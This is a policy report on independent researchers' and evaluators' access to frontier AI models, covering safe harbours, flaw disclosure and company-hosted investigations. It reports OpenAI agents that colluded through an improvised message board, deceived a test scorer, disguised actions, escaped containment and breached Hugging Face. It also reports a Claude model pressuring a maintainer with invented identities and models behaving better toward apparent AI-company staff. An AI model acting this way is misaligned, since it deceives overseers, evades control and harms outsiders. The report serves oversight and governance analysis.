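Many developers' terms of service forbid what safety researchers need to do to test a model. A researcher who asks a model for dangerous content to see whether it refuses looks much like a customer who wants the content. The company may close the researcher's account, which may also end their access for unrelated work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes this as an implicit threat to ban people who expose safety flaws.

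American law adds to the uncertainty because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. However, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an analysis by the researchers' advocacy project disclose.io, points out that nobody can rely on that policy in court. The policy also concerns security, such as break-ins and stolen data, so it may not cover a researcher who studies racial bias or bad medical advice.

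The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for studies of AI "trustworthiness", but the Copyright Office refused in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

The refusal was less damaging than it sounds. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office saw little need for an exemption because common testing methods, such as prompts that test a model's safeguards and queries beyond the normal rate limit, don't break this rule. The Center's coalition had asked for that clarification, so it had reason to present the result as a win. The ruling gives researchers an argument if a company threatens them under this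 Act, but no protection under other laws. Another round of exemptions is now under way, and supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

Rate limits matter most for rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies, a tester needs about 30,000 queries. At 1,000 a day, that takes a month. If the developer changes the model during that time without announcing it, the tester may unknowingly mix results from two versions.

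Safeguards can also block people who use a model as a research tool. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. They finished the work with an open-weight model on their own computers. A researcher who wants to study the closed model itself cannot substitute an open one.

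Hugging Face, a victim of OpenAI's agent in the same incident, had no chance to test the agent beforehand because outsiders had no access to the model.

### The call for a safe harbour

In March 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues set out the proposal in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They wanted companies to make a legal promise not to sue researchers who follow established rules for reporting flaws, and a technical promise not to close researchers' accounts or otherwise penalise them for the research.

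Legal protection and guaranteed account access are each weak alone, because a researcher with only one can still lose the account in the middle of a study or face a lawsuit over the results.

It is hard to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues proposed that independent third parties help review applications in advance, or at least hear appeals after a ban. They argued that the present rules mainly deter honest people, since criminals ignore terms of service. That is a good argument about lawsuits but a weaker one about bans, because closing an account does slow an attacker down. Requiring advance review seems reasonable for tests that could produce instructions for a weapon.

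OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere already allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. Other companies protected only traditional security research, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the same research, called company practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome".

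In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, offered companies a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The safe harbour covers unexpected and unsafe behaviour as well as security, which fills a gap in the Justice Department's policy. But adoption is voluntary, and the companies with the most important models have kept more control.

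OpenAI selects the members of its outside testing network, commissions their work and may use some of them for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, tells researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists and to notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These rules are normal for a software bug that criminals could exploit the same day, but they suit a study of bias less well, because such a study needs thousands of examples and readers gain nothing from a delay.

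Legislators have done less than the companies. Disclose.io reviewed ten frontier AI bills in seven states, including the laws of California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York, and found no safe harbour for good-faith security research in any of them. The FRONTIER Act has none either. Connecticut's law comes closest because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has granted, so a test with the owner's permission doesn't count as one. This mainly helps people who use a model to test someone else's system, and a developer can still ban a person who tests the model itself.

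The review also warns that these laws could make matters slightly worse, because a developer that must reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks has another reason to refuse requests that look suspicious, including honest ones. Disclose.io rightly presents this as an inference, since companies refused such requests before the laws existed. Lawmakers could easily add a sentence stating that the law doesn't require developers to block authorised research.

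The most developed safe harbour is still the one in the EU's voluntary code, although it is limited to evaluators of systemic risks.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Even a researcher with full legal protection may not know whom to tell about a flaw in an AI model. In computer security, people who find a flaw normally report it privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that his practice for AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), he found it unclear whom to warn when a flaw in a model also affects every company that builds on that model.

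At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure as one solution. It would adapt the disclosure procedure used in computer security to faults that are partly matters of judgement. A crash is plainly a bug, but a company and a researcher may disagree about whether a model's advice is harmful. Ghosh's framework included a way to settle such disputes, automated checks of reported flaws, and fuller documentation of what a model is for.

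*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers can reproduce and sort the reports more easily. It also proposes that developers run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, and that a shared system pass each report to everyone it might concern.

The shared reporting system is the most valuable part, because a fault in one model often appears in others. Suppose five developers sell models with the same fault and a researcher reports it to one of them. Without a shared system, the other four may learn of it only when the researcher publishes, at the same time as anyone who wants to exploit it. But a leak from the system would expose unrepaired faults in several products at once, so the system would need strict limits on who sees a report before the fault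 is repaired.

California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. A model giving a teenager a dangerous answer or reproducing a memorised novel would fall far below that threshold, so outsiders have no official place to report most of what they find.

### Would a safe harbour be enough?

A statutory safe harbour would place little burden on the state or developers. The state wouldn't have to license auditors or build secure facilities, and developers wouldn't have to show anyone their weights. Developers' main added work would be reviewing disputed bans and handling more reports. Researchers could still choose their own questions, which the American audit laws and bills don't let them do. A safe harbour would probably provide much of the benefit of required access for hazards that show up in ordinary use, such as bad advice,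 bias, privacy leaks and copied text.

It is uncertain how much more research a general safe harbour would produce. Betley, Cooper and the others did their work without one, which suggests that the present obstacles don't stop determined teams at good institutions, but studies that people abandoned out of fear are hard to count. At the 2024 workshop Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, who favours legal protection, said that real examples of discouraged research would help the cause, which implies that advocates had too few. The gain is likely to be largest among researchers who lack a university's legal support, and they may also ask questions that the usual laboratories don't.

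A company's own promise would achieve less than a statute. The company can withdraw the promise, interpret "good faith" narrowly or limit it to people it has approved. The promise also can't bind a prosecutor. A legislature could define good faith and let someone outside the company decide appeals against bans.

A safe harbour can't give outside researchers access to a model that the developer hasn't released, so it can't affect the decision to release or protect anyone from an agent that escapes during a test. It also doesn't give testers a version without safeguards, so a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model won't know whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it.

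Hidden faults are the hardest for outsiders to find, because some of the best methods in the auditing experiments needed functions that an ordinary chat window lacks. A safe harbour also does not give anyone the right to read a company's records. Public testing might reveal that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, but only those records could show whether the company's staff already knew.

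## Investigations inside AI companies by agreement

A few developers have let outsiders read some of their internal records, although no law required it. Each company negotiated with the investigators over what they could examine, how long they could stay and what the company could cut from their report. These cases show what voluntary access can achieve when a company cooperates, and what the company can still withhold.

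### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate, cooperated to cheat on a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the process. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

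The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI let them use one of its models for free to analyse the data, and they estimate this use was worth about $400,000.

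The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and this selection proved too narrow. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had improvised. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding.

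They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Few outside evaluators can make a check like this, because it requires two sets of records to compare.

The investigators couldn't query the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI staff for data instead of retrieving it from the company's systems themselves.

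### What the outsiders added

Before the outside study came out on 26 August, OpenAI had already disclosed the attack on 21 July and described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the study. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
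|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Main period | May to late July | 7 to 13 July |
| Why the agents attacked | They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions and other useful material | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it |
| The agents' instructions | Exact prompt not given | Described in general terms |
| Warnings that staff missed | Several, from May onwards | Not examined |
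| OpenAI's planned repairs | Described | Outside the agreed scope |

The outside investigators' most useful addition was the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were trying to hide from the scorer how they had obtained them. Most press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers. A developer might respond to theft by hiding the answers better, but if the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, it also has to worry about whether its own logs are accurate. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, all of them small and obvious tests of the method.

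The study also put numbers on the incident. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

This meets the standard for transparency because the public learned something important that OpenAI had not disclosed. It is harder to say how much OpenAI would eventually have published without the outsiders, because its own inquiry was still under way during their visits and its report drew partly on their work.

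The study contains little about early detection because the investigators arrived after the harm. OpenAI's report is more informative. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI didn't link the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

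OpenAI's own staff saw these warnings in June, and an outsider working there could have seen them too. To prevent the attack, the outsider would have had to understand the warnings better than the staff did and reach someone with the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

### The limits of the OpenAI study

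OpenAI set the period under study, and the two sides agreed to limit the investigation to the seven questions. The investigators therefore didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or the extent of the security breach. They also didn't ask whether the agents had behaved this way elsewhere, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. Answers to these questions would be more useful for preventing another incident than a complete account of this one.

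OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general description of its scope and terms. It cut some context about how the main model was trained and used, and the report marks the gap. The investigators say that OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to their conclusions. They also disclose that they changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

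Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to accept uncritically the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. More people and more time would have helped with the volume of material, but a legal right of access would not have solved that problem.

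### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next large investigation, METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic so much that safety work and regulation couldn't keep pace. This danger had not yet caused harm. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

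METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

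METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

The investigation also showed how a company's public and private accounts can differ. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below double, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible, but "about double" would have been more informative.

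In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review is a real gain in transparency but weaker evidence of early detection, because the figure of 1.97 came from numbers Anthropic already had. METR gave those numbers a less reassuring interpretation and made it public.

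Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, since the study was about the dangers of fast progress, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same. METR did publish a table describing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

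Anthropic also dropped part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The public therefore still has no independent figure for this split, which is one of the most useful measures of a developer's priorities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

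METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That risk would be smaller for an auditor with a statutory right of entry.

### Reviews and tests before release

Most voluntary access is much shallower than this. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it received ten business days of access to the model, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

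METR tested the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR explained in June that it would have needed harder tasks to do so. Better access would not have provided them. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of background information on earlier models.

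Outside reviewers have also corrected a company's published reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The mistake was small, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and few outsiders could have found it without the survey data. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

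Some outside tests have led developers to change their safeguards. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In September, OpenAI said that some of these reports had led to fixes. It also said that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could together let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testing can catch flaws early, although the account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the arrangement works.

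Bot Mutiny reports a similar result from a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this.

After a developer fixes a problem, testers need to check the fix, but developers don't always allow time for this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not verify whether the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. The article also notes that companies have no obligation to listen to these testers. A law could address both problems by forbidding release until the tester has checked the final version, though this could cause delays.

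### Who decides what the public reads

Companies have had quite different powers over METR's publications, and they have used them differently.

| Publication | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Ask for redactions | Small cuts that did not affect the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approve the release of non-public evidence, without editorial control | Four companies took part |
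| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | Cuts to some context about the main model |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, only minor changes |
| Anthropic acceleration study, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

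Sato of METR described what was cut from the GPT-5 evaluation, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence for the report about the risk of agents causing harm inside a company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had a right of veto but did not use it.

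Judging by the table, banning vetoes would not be enough. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the strongest formal power, but removed most of the important evidence in November, when it had only a right to redact. The difference probably comes from the subject, since the speed and methods of a company's research are among its most valuable secrets. A law would have to specify who decides when the company and the evaluator disagree about a redaction.

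Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. She says this would let other companies copy good practices, outside scientists form their own views, and everyone tell competent evaluators from lenient ones. She accepts that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. The Hugging Face report comes fairly close to her standard, while the Anthropic study falls well short, though this is not METR's fault.

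Other companies publish less. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing group, tested Google's Gemini under an arrangement that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test may have helped Google, but it gave the public little information about Gemini's safety.

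### The offer of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether companies kept their safety promises, and examine how models were trained as well as how the finished models behaved. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days.

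The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, answered on 18 September with a list of conditions. It said embedded evaluators should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, be able to speak to the board and publish their results freely, and be protected from retaliation. The forum also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the dozens who signed.

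Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

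According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the companies sought this control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. The accounts rest partly on anonymous sources, but neither company denied wanting some control in its reply.

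On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026) said that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can examine that material and report their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

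The worry about leaks has some basis. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. If six evaluators can see a company's secrets as an employee would, thieves have another reason to target the organization that employs them.

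### Can guests be independent?

Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluation but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The pollution audits in Gujarat support that view. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment for its assessments, but it still depends on companies for access.

Friendships with staff may influence auditors who work at a company every day more than money does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff become their friends and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo says that auditors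 need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators can't easily get that access without some cultural capture. Rotating them between companies would help, but it would also make the companies more afraid of leaks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and has social ties that would disqualify an accountant. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, as the cancelled check on computing power illustrates. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it independently is harder to reconcile with METR's record. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, pointed out a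 miscounted survey answer and told readers how much the company had redacted.

Working inside the company may also distort the tests. Krywko describes experiments by the research group Transluce, which gave models identical tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who tests a model from a company account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Evaluators should therefore run some tests under ordinary identities.

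### Government testers and the White House

A government institute doesn't need a company's fees, which removes one conflict of interest. But it may have others, as the American testing centre shows.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. A White House official spoke of coordination problems, a reasonable concern when several agencies test the same models. The following month, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials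 at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

None of this proves that anyone has altered a test result, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no way to tell. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that officials have good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer or a foreign power, but little reason to look for models that favour the president's own administration. An independent researcher would be more likely to test for that.

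The White House can also influence a release without a statute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. The White House was apparently concerned about the model's hacking abilities and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. Those may be good reasons, but the public can't judge them when the request is made privately.

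Government testing carries its own safety risks. In August LawAI listed the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the institute's tests, a Claude model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Requiring more outside tests would create more opportunities for such accidents unless testers also improve their containment.

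### What compulsion would change

A legal duty to grant access could remove the company's control over several decisions that shaped these investigations. If it did, OpenAI could not have limited the inquiry to seven questions about a few weeks, and Anthropic could not have cancelled the check on its computing power. Evaluators would not have to weigh every criticism against the risk of losing access. The duty would also apply to developers that have never invited outside investigators, about which these cases provide no evidence.

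Redaction would still be necessary, but someone other than the company could make the final decision about what to redact. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let officials challenge excessive redactions. Officials might still agree with Anthropic that disclosing some details of its research would speed up its rivals. The evaluator could then at least state that an independent official had examined the redactions, which would be more reassuring than the company's word alone.

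A statute would do much less to relieve the shortage of evaluators. METR studied Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half people, and it would have to hire many more to do the same at a dozen companies. A statute also would not give evaluators harder tests, better methods for reading millions of words of transcripts or emotional distance from the people they work beside. If the law gave access only to a testing centre under White House direction, evaluations might depend on the administration instead of the company.

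Cooperation would be the hardest thing to preserve if access were required by law. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data, extended the visit from two days to six and collected new records when the first set proved inadequate. A law could order a company to hand over records and make staff available for interviews, but it would be much harder to make an engineer tell investigators, unprompted, that they had asked for the wrong file.

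## What researchers, evaluators and developers say is needed

Since 2023, several groups have asked researchers, evaluators and developers what access they need or could safely give. The answers would help a legislator list what a developer must provide, but they are weaker evidence on whether the law should require it, because most of the people consulted have a stake in the outcome.

### What researchers wanted in 2023

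In an early GovAI study, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers, mostly for half an hour each, and examined 66 papers on AI safety. Eight of the 12 were affiliated with universities, though two of them were on sabbatical at companies, and the other four worked for AI firms.

Seven of the eight academics said that access largely determined which projects they took on, and one said their laboratory had passed over entire projects for lack of it. The published papers fit this account. Company researchers studied their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics had that kind of access in only one of 18 and relied mainly on open models. The sample of papers leans towards industry because the search began with the publications of five AI organisations.

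The most widely shared complaint was a lack of basic facts about the model being queried, such as its version and how the developer had trained it. Eight interviewees, including three of the four from companies, wanted this information. Without it, researchers can easily explain a model's behaviour wrongly. One author blamed a model's odd behaviour on a training method that uses human ratings, then learned after publishing that the developer hadn't used it. An interviewee gave the example of a model that resists being shut down. This is more worrying if the model developed the tendency by itself than if its training examples encouraged it, but an outsider can't tell which happened without seeing the training data.

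Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs", programming interfaces that would let researchers see output probabilities, train models further, get information about the models and keep using old versions after new ones appear. The interfaces would also offer "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. With models of different sizes, a researcher could test whether a dangerous skill appears only above a certain size.

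The proposal left out access to a model's internals as too sensitive to grant while the methods for using it were so immature. That advice is now outdated, since Anthropic has used its models' internals to find signs that they recognise a test even when they don't say so.

### Six developers in 2024

The following year, Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen of the consultancy AWO reviewed six developers with Mozilla's support, using desk research and interviews with outside researchers. They found that developers act as gatekeepers and that researchers face several practical obstacles. OpenAI took four to six weeks to review an application for subsidised queries, and Anthropic took about four. Most developers didn't make clear when they had changed a model or the filters around it, so researchers repeating a study couldn't be sure they were testing the same product. None of the developers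 shared information about how people used their models.

Harrington and Vermeulen also warn that a company might supply a slightly different model through a research API than it sells to the public. They therefore advise anyone studying a released product to use the ordinary interface. This is a good reason for a law to guarantee access through both the research API and the ordinary interface.

According to press reports cited in the review, developers hesitated to show unreleased models to the UK's testing institute because other countries might then demand the same access. They also wanted to know how the institute ran its tests, how long these would take and how it would report back. Those are fair questions, and a statute could settle most of them by setting a timetable and requiring a published procedure.

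Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers shouldn't make the final decision about who gets deeper access, and that legislation might be necessary. They cited Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act as a model, but at the time no one could have known how slowly it would work.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

By 2026 the discussion had turned to standards. The EU's code of practice expects developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In May there was still no shared working definition of access, risk or safeguards, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

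Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of evaluator access, which Hurel and colleagues adopted for RUSI's study. The levels match black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and each also sets out what the developer must tell the evaluator. At the lowest level, the evaluator receives basic documents. At the middle level, the evaluator receives detailed documents about the model's safeguards and earlier tests. The highest level adds the training data and the reasons for design decisions.

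Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence a reader can place in their conclusions, using four "AI Assurance Levels". Even an auditor who has a model's weights may depend on the company's word that these are the weights of the model it sells. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

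They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. A legislature could therefore require level 2 within a few years, but it couldn't honestly tell the public that audits would catch a developer determined to deceive the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model. The yearly audits in Illinois would benefit from such a rule.

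### RUSI's map of the risks

Security is a central concern for developers when outsiders ask for deep access, and RUSI's taskforce tried to break that concern down into specific risks. With support from Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts through three online workshops in late 2025 and individual conversations. The experts included evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff of frontier developers.

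The resulting matrix rates types of access against seven categories of security risk, plus "weaponisation" as a possible outcome. The summary refers to six types of access, ranging from ordinary queries to access to the computers that run the model, but the matrix has eight rows. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes only a little.

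Permission to change a model ranked as the most dangerous type of access, because an intruder could remove the model's safeguards or plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. Ordinary queries and test results ranked as the least dangerous overall, though queries still carry some risk because a competitor can train an imitation on a large number of a model's answers.

The ratings are expert judgements. They don't measure how likely a leak is or compare researchers with ordinary customers. Queries receive a "high" rating for helping people get round safeguards, though any customer can try that once a model is on sale.

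Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real cases, such as the theft of login tokens from a sales chatbot, come from other settings. The clearest exception is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is strong evidence against giving researchers copies of a model, but weak evidence about the danger of letting them work on the developer's computers.

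### One request, from rating to safeguards

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a closed model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. The team asks for the activations from three of the model's layers as the model answers 20,000 prompts. This counts as read-only access to model internals in the matrix.

| Risk | Rating | What might happen | Safeguards from the RUSI study |
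|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights | A sealed computing environment with no export, logged sessions, screening of staff |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | A rival learns enough to build a similar model | An interface limited to the task, review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | The team can't change the model | None needed |
| Safety bypass | Medium | The internals reveal weak points in the safeguards | A time limit, an agreement on how to report flaws |
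| Weaponisation | Medium | An attacker uses the findings to do harm | Vetting, prompt reports of dangerous abilities to the developer |
| Accidental exposure | High | Someone leaves files in a badly configured online store | Software that blocks leaks, security training, a duty to report incidents |
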